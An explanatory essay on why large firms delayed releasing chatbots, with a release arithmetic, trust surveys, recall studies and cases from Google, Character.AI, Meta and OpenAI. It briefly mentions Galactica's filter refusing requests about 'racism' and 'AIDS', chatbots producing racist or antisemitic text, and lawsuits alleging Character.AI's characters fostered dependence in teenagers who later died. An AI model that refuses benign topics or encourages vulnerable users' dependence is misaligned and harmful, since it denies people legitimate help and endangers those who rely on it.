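# How reputation and competition affect when companies release imperfect AI products

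## Why the same mistake costs one firm more than another

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products often have to decide whether to release something they know makes mistakes. Chatbots are the main case. Their language models write fluent text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and some of what they write is false or has no basis in the model's sources. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. Developers have differed a good deal in how much hallucination they would accept at release. Between 2020 and 2022, some of the largest technology companies held back working chatbots while much smaller firms released theirs to the public. A common explanation is that an error does more harm to a well-known company.

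Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and gets the wrong answer, "two weeks". If the answer came from a chatbot made by a company they had never heard of, they probably doubted it and looked it up elsewhere. If it appeared at the top of the results page of the search engine they use every day, they may have believed it and eaten the rice. The error was the same, but the reader relied much more on the search engine. Here, accuracy expectation means how often users expect a product to be right before they use it.

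An incumbent is already a leading firm in a given product market. An entrant is new to that market, or holds a small share of it, and has little business there to lose. A large firm can be both. In 2023, Google was an incumbent in search and an entrant in chatbots. Reputational risk is the expected loss of trust, business or market value if a released product fails in public. Release caution means delaying, limiting or cancelling a release because of known or suspected flaws. This section examines the claim that incumbents face more reputational risk than entrants from the same flaw, and so show more release caution. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of this claim about the reception of Meta's Galactica and OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022.

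### The release decision as arithmetic

A firm with a flawed product gains something by launching now instead of waiting until the product is better. Call that gain G. Launching now also brings a probability p of a public failure that waiting would have avoided, and the failure would cost the firm L. Releasing now pays if

G > p × L

The ratio G/L is then the break-even chance of failure, above which the firm does better to wait. L depends on the value of the firm's existing business and the share of it lost after a failure. The firm's size determines that value, and accuracy expectations affect the share lost.

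In this invented example, two firms have built the same chatbot, which has a 20% chance of an embarrassing failure. Each would earn $120 million by launching early. One firm, a new entrant, has existing business worth $200 million. A failure would drive away 5% of it, or $10 million, so the expected loss is $2 million. The entrant would launch even if it knew the product would fail, because the $120 million gain exceeds the $10 million loss.

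The incumbent's customers are worth $10 billion to it. If they are no more demanding than the entrant's, a failure again drives away 5% of them, which now costs $500 million, and the expected loss is $100 million. Launching is still profitable, but only just. If the incumbent's users had instead assumed the product would be right, and twice as many leave when it is wrong, the loss doubles to $1 billion. The expected loss is then $200 million, so the firm waits.

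A smaller gain can cause the same delay, even when expectations play no part. If the loss is again $500 million, but $70 million of the chatbot's revenue would come from people who would otherwise have used the firm's own search engine and clicked on its adverts, the firm gains only $50 million on balance. That is less than the expected loss of $100 million, so it waits. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an incumbent gains less from a new product than an entrant does, because part of the new revenue replaces the incumbent's old revenue. Economists now call this the replacement effect. Arrow's argument depends heavily on the incumbent being a monopolist with no fear of entry.

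Once a rival launches, a firm can lose revenue by waiting. An incumbent with demanding users might stand to gain $50 million from launching a chatbot, after subtracting $70 million in lost search revenue, against an expected loss of $200 million. A rival then releases a similar chatbot. The incumbent will now lose the $70 million whether or not it launches, so that loss no longer counts against launching. If it would also lose a further $150 million of search revenue to the rival by waiting, the gain from launching rises to $270 million. This exceeds the expected loss, so the firm releases, even though the chatbot is just as likely to fail as before.

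| Situation ($ millions) | Gain from launching now | Loss if it fails | Expected loss at 20% | Break-even chance of failure | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrant | 120 | 10 | 2 | pays even at 100% | release |
| Incumbent, users no more demanding | 120 | 500 | 100 | 24% | release |
| Incumbent, users expect more | 120 | 1,000 | 200 | 12% | wait |
| Incumbent, old revenue to replace | 50 | 500 | 100 | 10% | wait |
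| Incumbent with both handicaps | 50 | 1,000 | 200 | 5% | wait |
| The same firm after a rival's launch | 270 | 1,000 | 200 | 27% | release |

An outsider cannot tell from an incumbent's delay alone which row of the table applies, but the firm's other choices may help. A company worried about its users' expectations can put a smaller share of its customers' business at stake by releasing the product under a different name or labeling it an experiment, but a label does not help a company worried about losing advertising revenue.

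The arithmetic takes the rival's move as given, whereas formal models of races let each firm respond to the other. More importantly, L counts only the firm's own loss. It includes harm to users or bystanders only to the extent that the harm leads to lost customers, lawsuits or a lower share price. A company could therefore work hard to prevent errors that look ridiculous in a screenshot while neglecting dangerous ones that nobody would trace to it.

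### Expectation and disappointment

Expectation disconfirmation is the standard explanation in marketing research for why more users leave when they expected more. Richard Oliver proposed it in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). In the model, a customer's satisfaction depends on what they expected and on the gap between that expectation and what they got. Satisfaction then influences their attitude to the product and whether they intend to buy it again. Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu vaccination.

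Disconfirmation is P − E, where P is the performance the customer perceives and E is the performance the customer expected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users expect a search engine to be right 95 times in 100 and a new chatbot 60 times, and that both turn out to be right 80 times. Disconfirmation is −15 for the search engine and +20 for the chatbot, so the search engine disappoints its users while the equally accurate chatbot pleasantly surprises its users.

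Later work weakens this somewhat. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, by Tse and Wilton, reports a laboratory experiment in which perceived performance affected satisfaction directly, on top of any effect from expectations. Poor answers therefore make users less satisfied with an entrant's product even when nobody expected better. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, a reference page for researchers, also records the objection that people who expect a product to be bad are not satisfied when it is. Errors hurt an entrant less when people expect little of it, but its product still has to be useful.

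### How far people trust search engines and chatbots

All this assumes that people expect more of a search engine than of a chatbot. At the start of 2023, as chatbots were arriving in search, Aleksandra Urman, a computational social scientist at the University of Zurich, had evidence that people expected a lot of search engines. She had asked people about two features Google already used to answer questions directly: featured snippets, which are extracts from a web page shown above the links, and knowledge panels, which are automatic summaries about a person or organisation. Almost 80% considered these features accurate and around 70% considered them objective, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Coming to Search Engines. Can You Trust Them?*. The work was unpublished at the time, and the article gave no sample size.

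The most useful current figures come from the polling company YouGov, which asked the same respondents about search engines and AI assistants in 2026. Among Americans who search online, 70% said they trusted information from a search engine and 28% said they trusted information from an AI assistant, according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*. For maps and navigation apps, the figure was 76%. YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026) puts the US sample at 2,000 adults. The US had the lowest trust in AI search of the 19 markets in the study, but the gap in Great Britain was about as wide, with 77% trusting search engines and 31% trusting assistants, according to Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines*. Neither news article included the question, so it is hard to know what respondents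 took "trust" to mean.

Some of that gap comes from people who do not use chatbots at all. Among Britons who already search with AI, 49% trust the assistants, and the difference from search is smaller. Their expectations matter more to a release decision than the general public's because they are the people who would see a chatbot's errors. People who search with AI also tend to check its answers. Search Engine Journal reports that only 17% of such users in America typically stop once they have the AI's answer, and that the most frequent users are the most likely to click through to the sources. Checking makes users less exposed to false answers and presumably less shocked by them.

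Surveys about AI on its own give very different totals depending on the scale. In two 2026 polls, though, about one American in ten had strong confidence in AI's accuracy, and a large group in the middle had some. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens, between March 31 and April 2, how much they trusted AI to "provide accurate information". Ten per cent answered "a great deal", 37% "a fair amount", 26% "not much" and 19% "not at all". In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), conducted in July and August, 9% of 1,036 US adults were "extremely or very confident" in the accuracy of what they get from AI, chatbots or search results, and 49% had little confidence in it or none. AP-NORC's question grouped chatbots with search results, so its figures don't show how much confidence people have in each.

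The AI summaries that search engines now show above their links fall in between, since they put a chatbot-style answer on a search engine's page. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults. Of those who had seen such summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, including 6% who trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or none. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Of those who had seen AI answers in search, 50% trusted them "strongly" or "somewhat". Many respondents described the answer as a first pass, which they checked elsewhere if the subject was health or politics.

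So people do not seem to trust a generated answer as much as the search engine around it. Half of those who see AI answers trust them, about the same as the share of British AI searchers who trust assistants. These figures come from different surveys, so the comparison is weak evidence. If it holds, the search company's extra exposure comes less from trust in the summaries than from the number of people who see them without choosing to. By February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries in search, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026).

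The Reuters Institute also found that 29% of people across the six countries trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Google's Gemini, and 12% each trusted Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. These shares include people who had never heard of the product, which lowers the figures for lesser-known products. After subtracting the share who distrusted each product, the figures were +12 points for ChatGPT, +7 for Gemini, +5 for Copilot and −4 for Meta AI. ChatGPT was by then the incumbent among chatbots, with 22% of people using it weekly. If the theory is right, OpenAI should have become more cautious as its users came to rely on it.

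There is little sign that the gap between search and chatbots has narrowed, although the evidence is thin. Settling the question would take a survey that had put the same question about both to comparable samples every year since 2023, but most of what exists is short comparisons by marketing firms. Digital Applied (2026) summarises a survey of 1,008 US consumers in which the share who found AI search more helpful than traditional search fell from 82% to 54% in a year, while 70% said they were using AI for search more. Orbit Media's *The AI-Search Adoption Survey* found that more than half of its respondents started a search by opening an AI app, but that this share was not rising and use of Google had not declined. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) tracks trust in AI brands, but its question is whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing", which is different from whether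 they trust its answers to be accurate. Not every survey finds low trust in chatbots. *Google still leads, but Gen Z and AI are reshaping search behavior* (2025) reported that 77% of Americans trusted them and 79% trusted AI search engines.

These surveys support the direction of the difference, which is large in the YouGov data. But none of them directly measures expected accuracy, which would require asking people what percentage of answers they expect to be right.

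### What car recalls show

Differences in expectations affect release decisions only if they lead to different losses. The closest test is *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006), which studied car recalls in the United States from 1975 to 1999. It found that highly reputed carmakers suffered a larger market penalty from their recalls. This supported the prediction that a good reputation hurts a carmaker that issues a recall, because a defect violates what buyers expected. The competing prediction was that a good reputation would help, because reputations change slowly and buyers would go on thinking well of the firm. According to a later review, *Reputation as a Benefit and a Burden?* (Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues, 2016), the penalty was a loss of market share and followed severe recalls in particular.

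A companion study, *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?* (Rhee, 2009), covers the same industry and years, with 46 carmakers and 1,853 recalls. Of these, 1,000 were severe, meaning that regulators saw a significant hazard. Rhee measured each maker's reputation for quality by averaging the problem rates that car owners had reported to *Consumer Reports* across all its models and the previous five years, then rescaling the result so that the best maker each year scored 1 and the worst 0. This score reflects a record of reliability, similar to the one a search engine has built up with its users. The number of recalls varied widely among makers, with 141 for Chevrolet and 30 for Toyota.

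Rhee and Haunschild also found that the penalty was smaller for firms with few equally reputable substitutes and for specialists with a focused product identity. The first condition matters because disappointed customers need somewhere else to go. Applied to search, it implies that an incumbent is safer while it has no equal and more exposed once a rival of similar standing appears. A rival's launch would then make both waiting and failing more harmful, so competition could either hasten or delay a release. The second condition would give little protection to a company like Google, which sells many kinds of product under one name.

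Rhee tested separately whether a larger penalty leads to greater care, by looking at which makers cut their recalls over time. Makers with strong reputations and makers with weak ones both improved, while those in the middle improved least. Rhee explains that a well-regarded firm has a standard to defend and a poorly regarded one has an obvious problem to solve, while a middling firm feels neither pressure strongly. An AI entrant with a bad name for accuracy may therefore also have reason to be careful, even though it has few customers to lose.

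Delaying a release makes most sense when the extra time lowers p, the chance of failure, and it may do so more for cars than for chatbots. Rhee interviewed 12 managers at Buick, Ford, Hyundai and Toyota, who agreed that carmakers had the technical and financial means to prevent recalls, so defects came from lapses of attention. Hallucinations may be harder to prevent. Delip Rao, a researcher who has built a fact-checking tool with AI, told Quartz in 2024 that whatever makes a model creative also makes it hallucinate. To the extent that this is true, a company that delays its chatbot for six months may give up six months of revenue and still face nearly the same chance of failure.

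### When a good name cushions a failure

Unlike the recall study, several studies reviewed by Zavyalova and colleagues found that a high reputation protected a firm. The share prices of such firms fell less after unexpectedly poor earnings. Their shares also held their value after the unrest at the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle, when other companies' shares fell. Firms with high reputations also lost less public approval after laying off staff. The usual explanation is that these firms have built up goodwill, so people give them the benefit of the doubt.

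Most of those events had nothing to do with whether the firm's products worked. A recall casts doubt on a carmaker's reputation for good cars, whereas a bad quarter mostly does not. By that reasoning, a false answer from a search engine resembles a recall, and a good reputation should offer little protection. But there is evidence of protection after product failures too. Cleeren, Dekimpe and Helsen, in *Weathering product-harm crises*, followed shoppers' first purchases of two Australian peanut butter brands after a severe product-harm crisis. Shoppers who had been loyal to a brand, or familiar with it, returned sooner, though this protection wore off with time. Dawar and Pillutla (2000), in *Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Equity*, argue that customers interpret a company's response to a crisis based on what they already expected from the company, so the same apology can work for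 one firm and fail for another.

"Reputation" may also cover two things with opposite effects: how favourably people regard a firm and how widely they know it. Wei, Ouyang and Chen (2017), in *Well Known or Well Liked?*, separated the two in a study of 126 crises at listed Chinese companies between 2008 and 2014. Being liked reduced the fall in a firm's value, while being well known made the fall worse and weakened the protection that came from being liked. Large technology companies are very well known, so this result favours the view that their failures cost more. Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, found that a product's reputation can also have the opposite effect to its maker's, though a new chatbot from a famous firm has only its maker's name and no record of its own.

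It is uncertain how much of this applies to software. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in *Product Recall*, found that research on recalls deals overwhelmingly with cars, food and consumer goods, and that nobody had combined the results in a meta-analysis. Estimates of a recall's effect on a firm's share price ranged from a 17% fall to a 6% rise. These studies can suggest the direction of an effect, but they cannot be used to estimate L for a chatbot.

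Zavyalova and colleagues offer the most useful way to reconcile the two sets of results. They found that a good reputation can help or hurt an organization depending on who is judging it. They studied donations to American universities whose sports programmes had broken National Collegiate Athletic Association rules between 1999 and 2009. As violations rose, highly reputed universities received less from non-alumni donors than other universities did, but more from alumni. The alumni identified with their university and defended it. Their support had a limit, though, and their gifts to highly reputed universities declined as the violations mounted.

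The same distinction applies to customers. Someone who buys a product only because it works has little attachment to the company. Zavyalova and colleagues give Apple's admirers, who see themselves as young and modern, as an example of customers who are attached. Most people use a search engine because it works, so if the theory transfers, a wrong answer would probably hurt Google more than Apple, at least among Apple's admirers. But disappointed users may also stay out of habit, to avoid learning another product. Olivier Toubia, a marketing professor at Columbia University, told Quartz that nobody was going to give up generative AI over Google's early errors in search.

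## LaMDA inside Google and Character.AI outside it

Google built two capable chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, and kept both from the general public. Two of the engineers who worked on them, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to anyone in September 2022. So the same people worked on similar technology, first for a company with a huge search business and then for one with no existing business. Few cases come closer to a controlled test of whether reputational risk makes companies more cautious about releasing products. The comparison is still loose, because the two companies had different uses in mind and engineers who leave over an unreleased product are probably the ones who worried least about releasing it.

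### Meena

Google announced its chatbot Meena in January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena as a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The researchers trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation, solely to predict what comes next. The paper's first author, Daniel Adiwardana, is better known as Daniel De Freitas.

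Human judges marked whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The two percentages averaged 79% for Meena, 86% for people and 56% for each of the two best rival chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot. Judges had to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, but they didn't score accuracy separately, and the fixed test conversations were mostly small talk. Some replies in casual conversation don't need to be true. In one chat, Meena wrote that it had heard of a cow that went to Harvard to study "bovine sciences", then added that horses go to "Hayvard".

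Outsiders could not try Meena. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was working on safety and bias and, given the difficulties, would not release a demo. They left factual accuracy to later work. They said Google might share the trained model with researchers in the coming months, but it never did. Google even filtered the sample conversations it published for sensitive or toxic replies.

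The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that De Freitas and Shazeer had pushed to open the chatbot to outsiders and add it to Google Assistant. Executives turned them down several times, at least once saying that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

### What Google measured in LaMDA

Google presented Meena's successor, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in May 2021. Its largest version had 137 billion parameters. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper published in January 2022, described attempts to make the model safer and more accurate. Shazeer was also an author, and a footnote marks his and De Freitas's contributions as work done while at Google, since both had left by then.

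To improve safety, the researchers had crowdworkers talk to the model, sometimes with instructions to provoke it. Other crowdworkers marked the replies that broke Google's rules against dangerous advice, violent and sexual content, slurs and harmful misinformation, among other things. The researchers then trained LaMDA to predict those marks. When a user wrote something, LaMDA generated several possible replies, discarded those it rated too unsafe and picked the best of the rest.

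To improve accuracy, Google's researchers taught LaMDA to check its drafts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. This is a form of grounding, or tying a model's answer to retrieved documents or database records. In one conversation, LaMDA wrote in a draft that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The model ran two searches, found nothing to support the claim and instead wrote, correctly, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

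The table shows results for the largest model. The safety figures come from conversations in which people were trying to provoke it. A reply counts as grounded if a known source supports its claims about the world, and replies without such claims are left out.

| Version | Safe replies | Grounded replies | Sensible replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 88.0% | 57.9% | 80.2% |
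| After fine-tuning for quality and safety | 94.6% | 67.9% | 92.8% |
| Full LaMDA, with search and other tools | 95.2% | 73.2% | 92.3% |

When people provoked LaMDA, about one reply in 21 still broke a safety rule. More than a quarter of its replies with factual claims had no support in a known source, although an unsupported claim can be true. Crowdworkers with access to a search tool did much better on both measures. Google therefore had evidence that LaMDA was unreliable.

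But the results also suggest that Google could have improved LaMDA quickly. Before fine-tuning, increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised safety only from 84.8% to 88%. Fine-tuning cut unsafe replies by more than half, using human-labelled data equal to less than 0.001% of the original training data.

Fine-tuning could not have removed every error, and with enough users even rare errors happen often. If 10 million people each received 20 replies and one reply in 1,000 was unsafe, there would be 200,000 unsafe replies, any of which could end up in a newspaper. A company that can release a new product to a huge audience on the first day is therefore more likely to have a public failure, and also has more to lose from one.

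### AI Test Kitchen

In May 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that would let the public try LaMDA. Google opened a waiting list that August and started with small groups of Android users in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. The headline refers to a claim by Google engineer Blake Lemoine, two months earlier, that LaMDA was sentient.

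Google's AI Test Kitchen app offered three LaMDA demos. One described an imaginary scene the user suggested, and another broke a goal, such as starting a garden, into a list of tasks. The third allowed open conversation, but only about dogs, as *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022) reported. Google warned that LaMDA "may display inaccurate or inappropriate content", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient*.

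The waiting list and the restriction to conversations about dogs suggest that Google feared what LaMDA might write. If it had worried only that people would expect correct answers, it could have labelled LaMDA an experiment and let them talk about anything. The demos also avoided the kind of question people type into a search engine, which would make sense if Google was afraid of giving wrong answers or of losing advertising revenue.

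Meta, by contrast, opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public that month, with similar warnings. The Washington Examiner noted that the chatbot then started making racist statements. Meta was about as well known as Google, so fame alone does not explain Google's restrictions. But Meta had no search engine that people relied on for answers, which fits the idea that Google was more cautious because people expected it to be accurate.

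### The staff meeting of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. At a Google staff meeting in early December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology, but that a mistake would hurt it more because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. Dean said the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving "more conservatively". CNBC reported these answers in an article that Newsio (2022) republished.

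Dean also argued that the technology was not ready for a broad release. He said that models like these "can make stuff up", for example that elephants lay the largest eggs. He considered accuracy especially important for anything resembling search, and bias, toxicity and safety for other uses. He said Google wanted to put the models into real products but had to get it right.

The executive's remark is very close to the theory of accuracy expectations. Gizmodo described another worry from the meeting, that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products. OpenAI had less to protect. At about the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted of ChatGPT that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". Google could hardly have given people the same warning about search.

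The meeting is the best evidence for the reputation explanation because Dean and Pichai spoke before anyone knew how the contest would turn out. Still, they were answering employees who feared that Google had fallen behind, and it was more comfortable to say that Google had chosen to wait than to admit it had been slow. They may also have had regulators in mind, since Google held at least 90% of the search market and was already under scrutiny as a possible monopoly. That same month, James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, spoke publicly about the risks of AI, and Curry (2022) warned in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* that careless launches could lead regulators to step in.

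### How Brin and Pichai explained it later

Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, was blunter in a talk at Stanford in December 2025. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said that Google had "messed up" by investing too little and not taking the idea seriously enough after its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He said Google was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

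Pichai gave his version in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He called LaMDA an early version of ChatGPT. He said Google had a "search quality bias" and so perhaps a higher bar for what it would release. But he also recalled that the internal version he saw was much more toxic, and that Google had no complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards answers that people rate highly. He thought Google could not have released it at that point.

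Both men were speaking with hindsight, after ChatGPT had succeeded and Google had recovered its position in AI. Pichai ran the company throughout and has an interest in attributing the delay to high standards. Brin's account is less flattering to Google, which makes it more believable, but he had given up his executive role at the end of 2019 and was not running the company when the decisions were made. He also does not think Google is always too timid. In the same talk, he regretted bringing Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, to market too quickly.

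Pichai's memory of a toxic model seems to conflict with the 95.2% safety score in the LaMDA paper. Both could be right if he saw a version without the safety filter and many of the replies in the paper's tests were safe because LaMDA had already discarded worse ones. RLHF goes further than filtering by changing what the model tends to write.

Google's lack of an RLHF version in 2022 is harder to explain. Researchers at OpenAI and Google-owned DeepMind had published the basic method in 2017, and Thoppilan and colleagues had already collected thousands of rated conversations. Google had the means to build one but had not made it a priority. A company that has no plans to release a chatbot soon has little reason to finish one. So the unready model was probably partly a result of Google's caution, as well as a reason for it.

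### Other explanations for the delay

Cost was a serious obstacle to putting a chatbot into search, but a poor reason for withholding a small demo on a separate website. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. LaMDA was expensive to run because it wrote several candidate replies for each one it showed, and could then make several searches. Still, ChatGPT had just passed a million users at the time of the staff meeting, and Google could have afforded to serve that many.

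The threat to advertising is harder to rule out. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote that December that language models could take market share from Google and replace it as the place where people start on the internet, although he expected Google to hold its position. Newsio reported that search revenue had grown only 4% from the previous year. A chatbot that answered questions directly might have reduced that revenue. None of the executives gave this as a reason, but they probably would not have said so in public even if it mattered. The best evidence against it is that Google also withheld Meena, which was built for small talk and could hardly have replaced a search engine.

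The dates are consistent with slow decision-making. Google took 31 months from announcing Meena to open a waiting list for its successor, LaMDA. After ChatGPT's launch, Google took only about ten weeks to announce a public chatbot, Bard. LaMDA cannot have become dramatically safer in those ten weeks, but Google now had more to lose by waiting.

Reputation is the best-supported reason for the delay. Dean and Pichai cited it at the time, and Brin later agreed with them. It explains why Google held back both chatbots if it includes embarrassment over offensive replies as well as wrong answers. The models' flaws were real, but Google's low investment helps explain why those flaws remained in late 2022. The worry about advertising may have added to the delay without anyone saying so.

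### Character.AI

Shazeer and De Freitas gave much the same explanation as Dean, but as a complaint. In an interview that The Verge quoted in October 2024, Shazeer later said that "there's just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun" and that he wanted to speed up the technology as much as possible. He was promoting his own company, so it suited him to describe Google as timid, but it is still telling that both sides of the dispute gave the same reason.

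Character.AI opened a test version of its service to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT appeared. Users could talk to characters that the company or other users had created, including imitations of celebrities, historical figures and people from films and games. A notice in each chat reminded them that everything the characters said was made up. In January 2023, Shazeer told The New York Times that these systems were designed for plausible conversation, not truth.

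Role-play avoided the problem that worried Google most. Thoppilan and colleagues had excluded a character's claims about its invented life from their test of groundedness, since a character who says "I baked three cakes last week" needs no source. They also had LaMDA play Mount Everest and answer questions about itself. Even before fine-tuning, 85% of its replies suited the role, but only 18% were helpful, meaning correct and useful. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 91% and 65%. The technology could therefore stay in character well before it could be trusted for facts, and Shazeer and De Freitas built a business on role-play.

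Character.AI is weaker evidence about reputation than it first appears, because it not only had no customers to lose but also chose a product in which a false statement did little damage. Google could have released a role-playing chatbot too, under another name. It did not, which suggests that it worried about offensive replies or its own brand even where accuracy hardly mattered.

In March 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put $150 million into Character.AI at a valuation of $1 billion. By 2024, the company was reporting about 20 million monthly users, many of them young. In August 2024, Google paid for a non-exclusive licence to its technology and rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $2.7 billion. Character.AI remained a separate company and kept the companion service.

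### Harm that accuracy tests would miss

By then, at least two children who had used Character.AI had died by suicide. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that he had become intensely attached to the service's characters and that the company had designed the service without adequate protection for children. Peralta's family sued in September 2025.

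A federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed in May 2025, including claims against Google, which said it had no part in designing or running the service. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before any trial on whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. In October 2025, it announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. It said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. The restriction came more than three years after the public launch.

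Character.AI declared bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, with a bid of more than $32 million. The bid was roughly 3% of investors' 2023 valuation of the company. Character.AI said the sale would exclude the accounts and data of under-18s.

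The families' allegations had little to do with hallucination. A chatbot can harm a lonely teenager without saying anything false, by encouraging dependence or responding badly in a crisis. Low expectations of accuracy protect a company when its chatbot gets a date wrong, but they do not protect a user who has become attached to the chatbot. Thoppilan and colleagues noted that people respond socially to human-like systems even when they know the systems are not human. If so, a notice that everything the chatbot says is made up offers little protection.

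Google's tests would probably have missed this kind of harm. Its safety rules covered self-harm, but raters judged replies one at a time, in conversations of only five to ten exchanges. The youngest raters were in the 18 to 24 age group. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not capture delayed effects, such as a user becoming dependent on the model. Even perfect scores for safety and groundedness would not have shown that LaMDA was a good companion for a 13-year-old.

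Google withheld LaMDA from the public, which had the benefit of keeping it away from vulnerable users. But that benefit had little to do with the concern Dean and Pichai described, which was about trust in Google's answers. If LaMDA had become accurate and polite enough for search, that concern would have given Google no reason to keep it from teenagers.

Reputation also did little to restrain Character.AI. The deaths led to lawsuits and lost the company many of its young users' conversations, but only long after launch. By the time Garcia sued, Google's payment had already bought out Character.AI's investors, and its founders had returned to Google.

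## Galactica and ChatGPT, November 2022

Character.AI avoided the problem of false answers by offering fiction. Meta's Galactica and OpenAI's ChatGPT opened to the public about two weeks apart in November 2022. Both answered factual questions and made things up. Meta withdrew its demonstration within three days. OpenAI kept ChatGPT online, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. The contrast seems to support LeCun's view that established companies have more to lose, but the products differed in many other ways.

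### Galactica

Meta built Galactica, a language model for science. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues trained it on 106 billion tokens, or fragments of text, 83% of which came from 48 million scientific papers (*Galactica*, 2022). The rest included computer code, reference works and descriptions of proteins and chemical compounds. Other developers mostly trained their models on text scraped from the web with little selection, and the researchers wanted to see whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would work better.

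Meta's researchers argued that language models would replace search engines as the way people reach scientific knowledge, and could write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. They used Galactica to help write their paper. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*, Meta advertised that the model could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more. Test results gave these claims some support. In a test of how well models knew equations, Galactica scored 68.2% and the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 49.0%. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, Galactica scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for a much larger Google model.

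In the same paper, Taylor and colleagues reported that the largest Galactica model chose the true answer only 26% of the time on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law and other subjects. The two rival models in the comparison scored 21% and 19%, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that 26% was still low. They called verification, meaning some assurance that a model's output is correct, critical for production use, but left it to future work.

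Users found errors within hours. David Chapman posted what Galactica had made up about bears in space. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Few Words About Bullshit*, shared a friend's examples of bogus science and mathematics written in a perfectly convincing style. Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, worried about papers that looked authoritative but were wrong. Some of the output was antisemitic. The demo's content filter refused requests for text about "racism" and "AIDS", according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*.

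Meta took the demonstration down on November 17 but left the model available to researchers. LeCun complained on Twitter that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it".

Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, was more apologetic a year later. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted, Taylor said his team of eight had been overstretched and had released "a base model without checks". The page had carried four disclaimers about hallucination. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project and that people had suddenly expected a product. She thought it hallucinated less than other models but fell too far short of what people expected.

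Pineau's explanation is close to expectation disconfirmation. But Meta had created many of the high expectations itself by presenting Galactica as a new way to use scientific knowledge. The expectations did not come from years of reliable answers on Facebook.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons this was hard to fix. Training had no source of truth to check answers against. A more cautious model would decline questions it could answer correctly. The people who wrote example answers for training drew on their own knowledge, which could differ from what the model had learned. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions, and that rewording a question could change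 whether it answered correctly.

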